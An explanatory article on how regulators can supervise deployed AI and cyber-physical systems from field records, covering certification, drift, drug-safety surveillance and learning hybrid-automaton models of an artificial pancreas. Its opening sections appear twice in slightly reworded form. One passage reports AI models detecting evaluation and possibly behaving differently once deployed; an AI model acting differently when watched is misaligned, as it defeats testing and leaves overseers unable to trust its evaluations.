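# How regulators can use data from deployed AI systems to supervise their safety

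## What does it mean to supervise an AI system from field data?

Supervising an AI system from field data means judging it by records of what it does in real use, and acting on that judgement. A regulator normally examines tests, simulations and design documents for a new aircraft, car or medical device before deciding whether to approve it for sale. Field evidence, which is evidence about safety from real use, comes later. It sometimes supports the approval and sometimes reveals a problem that nobody had thought to test for.

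Engineers and officials use the term "post-deployment monitoring" for collecting and analysing data on a system after it has entered use. EU law uses "post-market monitoring" for the duty it places on the company that supplies the system. The practice is new for AI. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reported in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that the field still lacks settled methods and even a common vocabulary. They drew on three workshops that the US standards agency NIST held in 2025, whose participants included about 200 outside experts.

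### The parties and the cycle

The manufacturer builds the system and applies for approval. The operator, such as an airline, a hospital or a robotaxi company, runs it from day to day. The user is the person who works with it or depends on it, such as a pilot or a patient. One person can be both operator and user, as is a diabetic who wears an artificial pancreas, a device that reads blood glucose and sets the flow of an insulin pump. The regulator is the public authority with the legal power to allow a product onto the market and to remove it. In some industries, an independent certifier recognised by the regulator does the technical examination.

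Their work runs in a cycle. The manufacturer writes a specification, which states how the system behaves, and lists the operating conditions (the places, users and circumstances) for which it wants approval. The regulator or certifier checks the system and grants certification, a formal judgment that it meets set safety requirements. Operators then use the system, which generates data. Someone analyses the data and reaches a finding, for instance that an insulin pump delivers more at night than its specification allows. If the finding is serious enough, the regulator issues a directive, a binding order to change, restrict, inspect or withdraw a system already in use. The manufacturer then revises the system or the specification, and the cycle starts again.

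*Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) points out that certification is a legal judgement and not a scientific one. A certified system counts in law as "safe enough", with a risk that the authorities accept, but certification does not guarantee that the system is safe.

People disagree about who should analyse field data. Certification today mostly requires manufacturers to show that they followed good engineering practice, so it depends on trusting the manufacturer. In *Certification Game for the Safety Analysis of AI-Based CPS*, Banerjee, Lamrani and Gupta (2021) propose that the certifier itself monitor real-world performance for departures from the specification. CPS are cyber-physical systems, machines in which software controls a physical process.

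### Why approval leaves a gap

According to Fisher and colleagues, the usual approach to certification assumes that a system will meet a finite set of hazards, that engineers can identify them in advance, and that the set will stay the same for the life of the system. These assumptions may be close enough to true for a machine with a narrow job in a closed room, but they are harder to believe for a system that works among people, on streets or inside human bodies.

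Engineers design and test AI systems against models of the user and the surroundings, and these models leave things out. Lamrani (2020) gives an example in *Operational Safety Verification of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, a doctoral thesis whose main case is the artificial pancreas. The blood-glucose model behind such devices does not capture all the variation caused by a patient's behaviour, mental state and physical activity. A controller can therefore pass every test against the model and still be used by a patient whom the model does not describe.

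An ordinary software component has a written description of what it should do. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) explains that a learned component's specification is its training examples, which never cover every possible input. Engineers have to assume that the component behaves sensibly on inputs that fall between the examples. They can also train a detector to raise an alarm at unfamiliar objects, and test it on unfamiliar objects held back from training. But the test result holds only if future surprises resemble the ones held back, and engineers cannot check that before the system is in use. This seems to me the strongest argument for field evidence, because a bigger testing budget would not remove this limit.

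## What does it mean to supervise an AI system from field data?

Supervising an AI system from field data means judging it by records of what it does in real use and acting on that judgement. A regulator normally uses tests, simulations and design documents to decide whether to approve a new aircraft, car or medical device before it is sold. Field evidence, meaning evidence about safety from real use, arrives afterwards. It can show that the approval was sound or reveal a problem that nobody had thought to test for.

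Engineers and officials use the term post-deployment monitoring for collecting and analysing data on a system after it has entered use. EU law calls the supplier's duty to do this "post-market monitoring". The practice is new for AI. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops that the US standards agency NIST held in 2025, whose participants included about 200 outside experts. It reports that the field still lacks settled methods and even a common vocabulary.

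### The parties and the cycle

The manufacturer builds the system and applies for approval. The operator, such as an airline, hospital or robotaxi company, runs it from day to day. The user is the person who works with it or depends on it, such as a pilot or a patient. One person can fill two roles. A diabetic who wears an artificial pancreas, which reads blood glucose and controls an insulin pump, is both its operator and its user. The regulator is the public authority with the legal power to allow a product onto the market and to remove it. In some industries, an independent certifier recognised by the regulator does the technical examination.

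Their work runs in a cycle. The manufacturer writes a specification, its statement of how the system behaves, and names the operating conditions, which are the places, users and circumstances for which it wants approval. The regulator or certifier checks the system and grants certification, a formal decision that it meets set safety requirements. Operators then use the system, which generates data. Someone analyses the data and finds, for instance, that a pump gives more insulin at night than its specification allows. If the finding is serious enough, the regulator issues a directive, a binding order to change, restrict, inspect or withdraw a system already in use. The manufacturer then revises the system or the specification, and the cycle starts again.

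Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018) point out in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that certification is a legal judgement, not a scientific one. A certified system counts in law as "safe enough" because the authorities accept its risk, but this does not guarantee that it is safe.

Who should analyse the data is less settled. Certifiers today usually ask manufacturers to show that they followed good engineering practice, so a certificate rests largely on trust in the manufacturer. In *Certification Game for the Safety Analysis of AI-Based CPS*, Banerjee, Lamrani and Gupta (2021) propose that the certifier itself monitor real-world performance for departures from the specification. (CPS, or cyber-physical systems, are machines in which software controls a physical process.)

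### Why approval leaves a gap

According to Fisher and colleagues, certification usually assumes that a system will face a finite set of hazards, that engineers can identify them in advance, and that the set will stay the same for the life of the system. These assumptions may be close enough to true for a machine with a narrow job in a closed room, but they are harder to believe for a system that works on city streets or inside the human body.

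Part of the trouble is that engineers design and test against incomplete models of the user and the surroundings. *Operational Safety Verification of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lamrani, 2020), a doctoral thesis with the artificial pancreas as its main case, notes that the blood-glucose model behind such devices does not capture all the variation that comes from a patient's behaviour, mental state and physical activity. A controller can therefore pass every test against the model and still be used by a patient whom the model does not describe.

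A machine-learning component lacks the written description of what it should do that an ordinary software component has. Its training examples are its specification, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), and they never cover every possible input. Engineers have to assume that the component behaves sensibly on inputs between those examples. They can also add a detector that flags unfamiliar objects, and test it on unfamiliar objects held back from training. But the test result holds only if the unfamiliar objects the system meets in use resemble the ones held back, and nobody can check that before deployment. This is probably the hardest argument for field evidence to rebut, because a bigger testing budget would not solve the problem.

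Manufacturers also cannot test every combination of conditions. Suppose that 20 features of a situation matter to a driverless car (such as weather, road surface, a dirty sensor or a cyclist on the left) and that each can take four values. That makes about 1.1 trillion situations, and at one test per second a manufacturer would need about 35,000 years to try them all. Testers therefore try only a sample, and the faults they miss show up in service, as happened with the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX.

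AI systems and their surroundings also change after approval. Manufacturers send out updates. Some systems adapt while in use, and Lamrani notes that an action which a learning system found safe in one context may be unsafe in another. New kinds of vehicle appear on the roads, and a hospital's mix of patients shifts. Such changes in the surroundings can cause drift, which is a change over time in a system's inputs or in the relation between its inputs and the correct outputs. If a scanner is used on older patients than before, its inputs change. If a new treatment alters what a given shadow on a scan means, the correct output changes even though the inputs may look the same. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a faster version for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, whose surroundings can change unpredictably during a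 session.

Finally, behaviour under test may differ from behaviour in use. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that let them improperly meet US emissions standards during regulatory tests, which Lamrani counts as a failure of the same kind. The difference can also arise without anyone intending it. Rao and colleagues cite cases in which AI models detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they act differently once deployed.

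Some departures from the approved state don't affect safety, as Fisher and colleagues acknowledge, and in those cases a system could reasonably keep operating without a new certificate. A regulator who finds a departure therefore still has to determine whether it affects safety.

### Three questions that can have different answers

Once an AI system is in use, a regulator may ask whether it behaves as certified, whether it is safe enough, or whether it is getting worse.

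An AI system behaves as certified if its behaviour in the field matches its specification within a stated tolerance, which is called conformance. The tolerance is needed because sensors are noisy and motors respond late, so no real machine follows its specification exactly. The regulator judges whether the system is safe enough by comparing the harm it does with a level of risk that society has decided to accept, and whether it is getting worse by comparing it with its own past.

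A hypothetical fleet of driverless shuttles covers 100 million kilometres a year. The manufacturer has specified that a shuttle brakes for any pedestrian within 20 metres, and the regulator has accepted up to 2 injuries per million kilometres. In the first year 100 people are injured, and in the second, after several schools open along the routes, 150 are. The logs show braking at 20 metres every time. The shuttles still behave as certified, and their rate of 1.5 injuries per million kilometres is within the limit, but they have become more dangerous, and chance would not easily explain the increase.

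If an update had instead changed the braking distance to 25 metres and injuries had fallen to 80, the fleet would no longer match its specification but would be safer than before. If 300 people had been injured in both years, with faultless braking at 20 metres, the fleet would match its specification and be no less safe than before, but it should not be on the road because the specification itself was bad. The remedy would be new limits on the routes near schools in the original story, a revised certificate after the update, and a redesign where the specification was at fault.

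Writers do not always keep these questions apart. Lamrani defines operational safety as assurance that a system behaves in the field as designed, which is conformance. Yet the thesis's examples of violated operational safety include the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, and it reports the claim that every component of that car was working properly and that the designers had overlooked something about the surroundings. If that account is right, the car could well have passed a check against its specification. Conformance is worth checking, because regulators can infer little from an approval once the system has departed from what they approved, but the check cannot replace a judgement about harm.

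### Waiting for reports, or going to look

Regulators of medicines faced the same gap decades earlier. A drug company tests a new drug on a limited number of selected patients for a limited time. After approval, as the FDA's *E2E Pharmacovigilance Planning* (2005) observes, a much larger population may take it within a short period, in settings unlike those of the trials. (The FDA is the US regulator of medicines and medical devices; pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of drugs for harmful effects.)

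Drug regulators first relied on passive surveillance, in which they wait for doctors, patients and companies to report suspected harm. According to *Adverse drug reactions monitoring*, such reporting systems date from the aftermath of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960. They are cheap, and they can detect unexpected harms because nobody has to decide beforehand what to look for. But people mostly do not report. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimate that over 90% of serious drug reactions go unreported. Reports are especially likely to miss drug reactions that are also common illnesses, because a doctor whose 74-year-old patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect the patient's painkiller.

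That painkiller was rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx. More than 80 million people took it between its launch in 1999 and its withdrawal in 2004, after a trial had shown that it raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. Moslemzadeh and colleagues asked how much sooner active surveillance could have exposed the harm. In active surveillance, the regulator or someone working for it collects data systematically, without waiting for a suspicion. Using the records of British family doctors, they identified patients who had had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure, and compared each patient's rofecoxib use in the three months before the event with their use in earlier three-month periods. With the first two years of data, this method already gave a risk ratio of 3.94 (95% confidence interval 1.88 to 8.25). A second method, which compared these patients with similar rofecoxib users who had stayed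 well, needed three years of data.

The team knew what it was looking for, which a regulator in 2001 would not have. Screening thousands of drugs against hundreds of illnesses also produces false alarms, and the wide interval leaves the size of the early signal very uncertain. Even so, finding a signal after two or three years instead of more than five is a large difference, and the records already existed. The US Congress drew a similar lesson from the affair. As *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes* recounts, Congress ordered the FDA in 2007 to build a national system for finding risks in health-care data, and the agency launched its Sentinel Initiative the next year.

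AI supervision still lags in using field data, even in medicine. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health-care tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The paper describes existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive. Some laws, including the EU AI Act, now require monitoring of high-risk systems.

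The comparison with drugs fails in two ways. A tablet from 2004 held the same compound as one from 1999, but an AI system may go through many versions in five years, so evidence about it needs a version number as well as a date. Unlike a tablet, an AI system can also record what it did.

### Events and traces

An event report describes one occurrence that somebody judged worth reporting, such as a crash or an overdose. Laws usually require reports of serious incidents, meaning events severe enough to meet a legal threshold. That threshold differs between laws, so two regulators can receive different numbers of reports about the same machine.

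Event counts mean little without exposure, the amount of use (in miles, hours, patients or queries) during which the events occurred. Suppose one robotaxi company reports 12 crashes over 6 million miles and another reports 4 over 1 million. The second company has fewer crashes but twice the crash rate, 4 per million miles compared with 2. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) find that the crash reports US law requires for automated vehicles come without a matching measure of exposure, and that several reports may describe the same crash. They add that even a correct rate can mislead if one company drives on quiet suburban roads and the other downtown. The reports alert the regulator to trouble, as intended, but they were not designed for comparing companies.

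Better evidence tends to come from a party with a stake in the results. Lin and colleagues point to a study that compared the crash rate of Waymo's cars with human benchmarks over 7.14 million miles driven with no human driver. The study was possible because Waymo's own mileage records were available, and public crash databases hold nothing equivalent. Lin and colleagues do not dismiss such studies, but they ask for open methods and, where feasible, independent replication.

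An operational trace is a time-stamped record of what a system sensed and did, whether or not anything went wrong. For an artificial pancreas, it would list glucose readings and insulin doses minute by minute. A regulator with traces can look at ordinary days and near misses, and can check conformance directly, which crash reports hardly allow. But a trace may not show why a system acted, and Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* that a regulator sometimes needs to know this. A car that speeds because it has misread the limit may leave much the same record of speed and position as one that speeds to avoid a collision.

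One way to use millions of rows of readings and doses, which nobody can read one by one, is to build a learned model, a mathematical description of the system's behaviour inferred from its traces rather than its design. The model may be a hybrid automaton, which consists of a set of modes, equations for change within each mode, and conditions for switching between them. An analyst can use the model to compute the reachable set, which is all the states the model can enter from given starting conditions. For the artificial pancreas, Lamrani treats blood glucose below 60 or above 180 milligrams per decilitre as unsafe. The analyst then checks whether the reachable set extends into either region, including by routes that no patient has yet taken.

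## How can a regulator learn a model of a deployed system from its records?

The operational traces of an artificial pancreas record glucose readings and insulin doses, but not the rule that turned one into the other. A regulator can ask the manufacturer for that rule or try to infer it from the traces. Imane Lamrani, Ayan Banerjee and Sandeep Gupta of Arizona State University developed a method for inferring it. Their first version, HyMn (2018), handles linear systems, whose equations only add up multiples of the variables. They later extended it to nonlinear systems as N-HyMn. Both versions produce a hybrid automaton.

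### The parts of a hybrid automaton

*Toward Operational Safety Verification Via Hybrid Automata Mining Using I/O Traces* (Lamrani, Banerjee and Gupta, 2020) defines a hybrid automaton as a list of six parts, ⟨X, M, E, G, R, F⟩. The table below applies each part to the paper's thermostat example.

| Part | Meaning | In the thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| X, variables | Quantities that change continuously, divided into inputs and outputs | Temperature, x |
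| M, modes | The distinct ways in which the controller can operate | OFF and ON |
| F, flow equations | How fast each variable changes in each mode | OFF: dx/dt = −x. ON: dx/dt = −x + 100 |
| E, mode changes | Which mode can follow which | OFF to ON, ON to OFF |
| G, guards | The condition that triggers each change | To ON when x ≤ 70, to OFF when x ≥ 80 |
| R, resets | The values that variables take at the change | x keeps its value |

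A guard consists of linear inequalities. Each compares either one variable, as here, or a weighted sum of several variables with a threshold. The thermostat's reset leaves the temperature unchanged, because a room cannot change temperature in an instant. An insulin pump's dose rate can jump when the pump changes mode, and the reset then specifies the new rate.

Suppose the room is at 80 degrees when the heater goes off. The temperature falls as 80e^(−t) and reaches 70 after ln(8/7), or about 0.13 units of time. The heater then comes on, and the temperature rises as 100 − 30e^(−t) and reaches 80 again after ln(1.5), or about 0.41 units. So the heater runs for about three quarters of the time.

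Someone who has only the temperature record can recover the model from it. On the rising stretches, the room warms at 30 degrees per unit of time when it is at 70 degrees and at 20 when it is at 80. The straight line through those two points is −x + 100, the ON equation. On the falling stretches, the rates at the same temperatures are −70 and −80, which gives −x. The curve turns upwards at 70 and downwards at 80, so those are the guards. HyMn and N-HyMn do much the same with more variables and messier curves, and without labels for which mode each stretch belongs to.

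### Learning from records alone

*Synthesizing Behavioural Models of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Automata Learning* (Ayoughi, Jodat et al., 2026) distinguishes active learning, in which the learner sends the system inputs and observes its responses, from passive learning, which uses only logs. An active learner can try to steer the system into every mode. A regulator with field records has to learn passively, which works well only if the logs cover diverse behaviour. Ayoughi and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by running the system on generated inputs until no new states appeared, but a regulator cannot do this with existing patient records.

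MELA learns a state machine, which is simpler than a hybrid automaton because it has states and transitions but no flow equations. Its developers applied it to a commercial detector of network attacks that has five states, from "Safe" to "Alert". MELA first turns numbers into categories, using the cut-offs that best predict the detector's state. For traffic volume, it set the cut-offs at 454 and 3,500 network flows. Across the detector and an aircraft autopilot, the learned models were 42% more accurate and had on average 49% fewer states and transitions than models built on cut-offs chosen by experts. The detector's written requirements covered only three of its five states, and the learned model showed how the detector behaved in the other two. A regulator could use a learned model to find behaviour that the specification doesn't cover.

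### HyMn: cutting, merging and fitting

HyMn cuts a trace wherever the slope of the controller's output changes suddenly. In Lamrani's test on a simulated artificial pancreas with three modes, these cuts produced 11 stretches of insulin delivery. HyMn merged the stretches that had the same constant dose rate, which left six candidate modes. The rate varied in four of these, and HyMn fitted a linear equation to each. All four equations were rate = 0.5G + 44.75, where G is blood glucose, so the four candidates were one mode. That left three modes, the correct number.

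HyMn fits the model by ordinary least squares. If v is the column of observed dose rates and H is the table of observed inputs, the coefficients are D = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀv. For a linear system with well-behaved noise, this estimate reaches the Cramér–Rao bound, so no other unbiased estimate from the same data has a smaller variance. HyMn also ranks the inputs by Fisher information, a measure of how much information the observations contain about each coefficient, and discards inputs that contribute little.

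To find a guard, HyMn collects the values of all variables each time the same mode change occurs. The simulated pump dropped from its middle mode to its lowest mode four times, with glucose at 118.07 three times and at 113.14 once. Glucose was falling every time, but insulin in the blood was sometimes rising and sometimes falling, so HyMn ruled out insulin as the trigger and inferred the guard G ≤ 118.07. The true threshold was 120. Part of the gap probably arises because glucose has already fallen below the threshold by the next reading. More recorded switches would bring the estimate closer, but a regulator should not treat a difference of two milligrams as a breach of the specification.

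HyMn did much worse on a real device. Lamrani applied it to records from the Medtronic MiniMed 670G, a commercial artificial pancreas that the FDA approved in 2016. This pump can change mode smoothly, so HyMn's search for sudden changes in slope missed real mode changes and flagged many false ones. The pump's glucose equations are also nonlinear, and the records contained only the glucose reading and the insulin rate, not the other values the controller computed. N-HyMn was developed to address these problems.

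### N-HyMn: finding the mode changes

N-HyMn looks for a change in the distribution of the readings, so it does not need a sharp corner in the curve. It slides two adjacent windows along the trace and computes the Pearson divergence between them:

PE = ½ ∫ q(y) · (p(y)/q(y) − 1)² dy

Here p and q are the probability densities of the readings in the earlier and the later window. Identical distributions score zero. If a pump delivers at either a low or a high rate, and the low rate accounts for 80% of the readings in one window and 20% in the next, the score is 1.125. N-HyMn marks peaks in the score as possible mode changes.

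The ratio p/q becomes very large where q is close to zero. N-HyMn therefore uses RuLSIF (relative unconstrained least-squares importance fitting), which replaces q with the blend αp + (1 − α)q, where α lies between 0 and 1. The ratio then cannot exceed 1/α. RuLSIF estimates this ratio directly, as a weighted sum of smooth bumps centred on data points, rather than estimating two densities and dividing one by the other.

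The analyst still has to choose the width of the windows. Lamrani recommends the time the controller's action takes to reach its peak effect. Rapid-acting insulin starts to work after about 10 minutes and peaks at about 30, and Lamrani used 20-minute windows.

N-HyMn then groups similar mode changes using the clustering algorithm DBSCAN. The analyst sets a distance and a minimum number of points, MinPts. A point with at least MinPts points within that distance is a core point. Neighbouring core points and the points near them form a cluster, and DBSCAN treats the rest as noise. Lamrani set MinPts to 10, so a record with 50 mode changes can yield at most five clusters. A mode change that occurs fewer than ten times cannot form its own cluster, which is a drawback for a safety check because a device may enter its emergency modes only a few times a year.

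### Resets, guards and flow equations

For each cluster, N-HyMn looks for an equation that gives the output just after the change. It tries every combination of inputs (255 for the eight inputs Lamrani used) and keeps the one with the lowest cross-validation error. To compute this error, it leaves out each data point in turn, fits the equation to the rest, predicts the missing point, and averages the prediction errors. When Lamrani compared glucose and carbohydrates as predictors of the 670G's mealtime dose, an equation in glucose alone was off by 0.146 units of insulin per hour. An equation in the carbohydrates the patient had entered was off by less than 10⁻¹⁵, so the pump was evidently computing the dose from the carbohydrates.

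To infer the guard, the condition that triggers a mode change, N-HyMn compares the inputs one and two readings before the change, since the condition must have been true at the later reading and false at the earlier one. Lamrani shows seven instances of one mode change. In each, the carbohydrate entry rose from 0 to between 2.66 and 3.33, while glucose barely changed, though its level ranged from 84 to 169 across the seven. N-HyMn inferred that the pump changes mode when the entry reaches 2.66, which is the smallest of the seven entries. Another candidate model from the same records put the threshold at 0.33, and the real rule may well be that any meal triggers the change.

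The flow equations come from polynomial regression. For two variables x and y, the second-order version fits a₁ + a₂x + a₃y + a₄x² + a₅xy + a₆y² to the observed rate of change. For one patient, Lamrani and colleagues obtained

dG/dt = −XG − 0.03G + 2.9

after they had dropped the negligible terms, where X is the insulin concentration in the tissue. Physiologists write the same relation as dG/dt = −XG + k₁(G_b − G), where G_b is the patient's resting glucose. The unrounded coefficients imply a G_b of 92 milligrams per decilitre, which is a normal value.

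This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the regression may have recovered an equation that was used to generate some of the data. The patient's records did not include X, so the team generated it with a simulator of diabetic patients. Lamrani's thesis notes that this simulator uses the same glucose model.

### How good is the learned model?

In its last step, N-HyMn runs the learned automaton on data not used for fitting and computes the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared gap between prediction and record. Lamrani had records from 60 patients who had used the 670G over three months, through a collaboration with the Mayo Clinic. In the scenario without a specification, N-HyMn produced six candidate models, with two to seven modes. The two-mode model was the most accurate, with an average error of less than 0.0001 units of insulin per hour, but all six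 met Lamrani's error limit of 2%.

A good fit does not establish how many modes the pump has, which a regulator would want to know when looking for an undeclared one. N-HyMn's cross-validation is also a weak test, because glucose readings are only five minutes apart and a left-out reading closely resembles its neighbours. Holding back whole days, as Lamrani did for the final comparison, is a harder test. Holding back whole patients would be harder still, and would better show whether the model works for a new patient, which a regulator needs to know.

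Computing time should rarely be an obstacle. *Operational Data-Driven Feedback for Safety Evaluation of Agent-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), the journal article on N-HyMn, gives the method's complexity as O(kn²), where k is the number of samples in the trace and n is the number of continuous variables. Doubling the trace length doubles the work, and doubling the number of variables quadruples it. Three months of readings at five-minute intervals are about 26,000 samples, which is very little for a modern computer.

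The derivation in Lamrani's thesis lists a worst-case term for the guard step that grows with the cube of k, but omits it from the final formula. The worst case would require a mode change at nearly every sample, so the omission probably matters little for an insulin pump, but it could matter for a controller that switches many times a second.

### When an open window looks like a new mode

The thermostat example also shows how the method can go wrong. If someone opens a window while the heater is on, the room still warms, but more slowly. The change-point detector then flags a new mode, although the controller's behavior hasn't changed. Lamrani labels this period ON*.

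Suppose the open window changes the ON equation to dx/dt = −x + 90. At 75 degrees, the room then warms at 15 degrees per unit of time instead of 25, and warming from 70 to 80 degrees takes 0.69 units instead of 0.41.

If the analyst knows that the thermostat has two modes and fixes the number at two, Lamrani expects a few ON* stretches to be treated as noise and leave the learned equations unchanged. If there were many, they would be merged with ON and distort its equation. For example, if the window was open for half of the ON readings, the regression would give roughly dx/dt = −x + 95 and predict a climb of 0.51 units, which is wrong whether the window is open or shut.

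If the analyst does not fix the number of modes in advance, ON* may survive as a third mode. DBSCAN offers some protection, because real switches to ON cluster near 70 degrees, while window openings are scattered across many temperatures. But it would not filter out a disturbance that depends on the temperature. If the occupants open the window whenever the room reaches 78 degrees, the record looks just like a mode change with a guard at 78, and a regulator might wrongly accuse the manufacturer of concealing a mode. More temperature traces would not resolve this, but a log of the heater's power would, because it would show no change when the window opened.

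### With and without a specification

In the first of Lamrani's two situations, the model-aware case, the regulator has a certified reference specification. The analyst takes the number of modes from it and simulates the specified model to fill in unrecorded variables. If the learned model fits the field data poorly, the device may differ from its specification. The team found an undeclared feature of the 670G by following up such a misfit.

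The specification can start as another kind of engineering model. Lamrani and colleagues point to tools that translate such models into hybrid automata, and suggest that a training simulator could serve as the reference for an aircraft. Many manufacturers will already have a specification for a runtime monitor (software that checks a system while it operates), and *Conservative Hybrid Automata from Development Artifacts* (2021) combines that specification with recorded traces.

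In the model-agnostic case, where no complete specification exists, N-HyMn fits models with different numbers of modes and keeps the one with the lowest error. A regulator can use that model to check a safety limit, for instance whether glucose can fall dangerously low, but not to decide whether the device does what the manufacturer promised.

The model-aware case looks easier, although the specification can mislead the analyst. If the analyst fixes the number of modes at two and the device has three, the analysis can merge the undeclared mode with a declared one, as happened with ON* and ON. The simulated variables also depend on the manufacturer's assumptions about the patient, so a misfit may come from the patient model rather than the device. A sensible regulator would run the analysis with and without the specification and look closely at any mode that appears only when the number of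 modes is left open.

### Surrogate models with an error bound

N-HyMn has no guarantee about its errors on future data. Lamrani and colleagues measure its error on held-back traces and leave formal guarantees to future work. García Soto, Henzinger and Schilling (2021) build hybrid automata from time series to a precision that the user sets, but this precision describes only how closely the automaton follows the recorded series.

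Other researchers have obtained guarantees by learning a simple model, called a surrogate, that predicts only one number about the system, such as the smallest gap between a car and a pedestrian during a manoeuvre. A surrogate does not reveal modes or guards, but researchers can sometimes prove a limit on how often its error exceeds a stated size.

Li, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning*, trained a small neural network to predict the smallest gap from conditions such as speed, distance and weather. They then measured the largest difference λ between prediction and simulation over K random runs. With confidence 1 − η, the difference exceeds λ in at most a share ε of all cases, provided that

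ε ≥ (2/K)(ln(1/η) + 1).

Setting ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001 requires 1,582 runs. If the predicted gap minus λ stays above the safety limit under all conditions, a regulator can be 99.9% confident that the car keeps a safe distance in at least 99% of cases.

Li and colleagues tested a driving system named LAV in ten simulated situations and could verify three. Failing the check did not always mean danger. In one emergency-braking case, the smallest gap that the surrogate predicted was a comfortable 5.5 metres, but the surrogate was so imprecise that λ was 6.9 metres, and the guarantee failed.

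They also found that LAV sometimes stopped in the middle of the road for no reason, in 26 of 3,000 runs of one situation and 1 of 3,000 runs of another. They discarded these runs and retrained the surrogate. This is a reasonable way to study the system's other behavior, but the resulting bound applies only to a car without the fault. A regulator would have to insist that the data include these runs.

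*Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that tolerates an inaccurate surrogate model. The method fits the surrogate to half of the runs and computes its errors on the other half. With 100 held-out runs and a target of 95%, the margin d is the 96th smallest error. The surrogate's prediction for a new run will then be within d of the true value with at least 95% probability. A less accurate surrogate gives a larger d, so the result is "unknown" in more cases. When that happens, the method splits the range of conditions into smaller regions and repeats the analysis. For one requirement on a lane-keeping assistant, it classed 77% of the range as safe, 22% as unsafe and under 1% as unknown.

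A surrogate can be accurate without any such proof. In *GAS*, Joshi, Hsieh and colleagues (2022) replaced whole vehicle systems with polynomials and compared the results with full simulation. For a farm robot that drives between rows of crops, the polynomial's estimate of the probability of staying in a safe position agreed with the simulation at 99 of 100 time steps and took less than half the computing time. Manufacturers may find this useful when they redesign a vehicle, but a regulator would have to repeat the comparison for every new system.

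All three teams used simulations, and Li's and Fan's proofs assume that the runs are independent random draws from the same distribution as future cases. Field data often violate this assumption, because successive readings from one patient are not independent and the population of users changes over time. A regulator could probably adapt Fan's method by treating each patient or trip as a single draw and sampling them at random. The guarantee would then apply to the next patient or trip from the same population, as long as that population did not change.

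### What breaks the method

Hidden variables are a problem even when the predictions are good. According to Lamrani, the 670G's controller uses five quantities to compute a dose, and only one of them is observable. Some earlier methods could not handle hidden states at all. *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (2018) notes this limitation in one framework. N-HyMn addresses the problem by adding recent glucose readings and doses as inputs, since these carry some information about what the controller was computing.

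The predictions improve, but the equations become hard to interpret. In one mode of the learned 670G model, the background insulin rate depends on the current glucose reading with a coefficient of 8.24, on the previous reading with −8.09, and on the rate of change of glucose with −41.39. If the rate of change is the difference between the two readings divided by five minutes, these terms largely cancel, leaving about −0.04 times the current reading plus 0.19 times the previous one. The controller would then be far less sensitive to glucose than the raw coefficients suggest. A regulator who compared those coefficients with the ones in a specification would find large but meaningless discrepancies.

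The method also cannot learn a mode that does not appear in the records. If the learned automaton has fewer modes than the specification, Lamrani and colleagues conclude that traces are missing and that the manufacturer should supply them. This works only for declared modes, because a regulator will not know to ask for traces of an undeclared mode that is absent from the records.

Biased records are harder to notice, because the learned model may fit them perfectly. Lamrani and colleagues ask for data from different times of day, activities, mental states and surroundings. If most of the traces come from patients who eat regular meals and sleep through the night, the flow equations will describe those patients, and held-back data from the same group will not reveal the problem. They also assume traces without noise, on the grounds that most controllers filter their sensor data before using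 them. A regulator who receives unfiltered readings therefore needs the manufacturer's filter.

The most serious limit applies to controllers that were themselves trained by machine learning. A neural network that steers from camera images may have no small set of modes, because its output can vary continuously with thousands of pixel values. An automaton that followed it closely could need more modes than anyone could inspect. Joshi and colleagues avoided this difficulty with the farm robot by modelling the network's errors. They measured the error in the network's estimate at 121 combinations of heading and position, and fitted polynomials to the average and spread of the errors. *CHyLL* (2025) uses a neural network to learn the motion of a hybrid system from time series alone, without needing to know its modes or guards first, but a regulator would still have to extract something from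 the network that can be compared with a specification.

If a controller adjusts itself, a model learned in March may no longer describe the device in June. Lamrani and colleagues' *A Passive Online Technique for Learning Hybrid Automata from Input/Output Traces* (2021) presents a method that updates the automaton with each new trace, and demonstrates it on an engine timing system with ten traces. They do not say how often a regulator should relearn the model.

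## How can a regulator check field behaviour against what was certified?

A regulator with records of a device in use still has to decide whether they match the specification. *Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process* (Rausch and Oehlerking, 2018) separates conformance checking, which compares existing observations with a model, from conformance testing, in which the tester also chooses the inputs. Field records mostly allow only checking. A single observation that the certified model could not have produced disproves conformance. Matching observations add confidence but cannot prove it, however many there are, because the next one may not match.

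The result also depends on how much the specification allows. An insulin pump whose specification permitted any dose at any time would pass every check. Later analysis cannot make up for a vague specification, so a regulator has to insist on a tight one before approval.

### The distance between two traces

The simplest check feeds the recorded inputs into the certified model and compares the model's output with the device's. The device conforms if the outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. This check can fail a device that is only slightly late. Suppose the model raises the insulin rate from 1 to 3 units per hour at 8:00 and the pump does so at 8:02. For two minutes they differ by 2 units per hour, so the pump fails at any tolerance below 2, although a two-minute delay hardly matters for insulin that takes half an hour to reach its peak effect.

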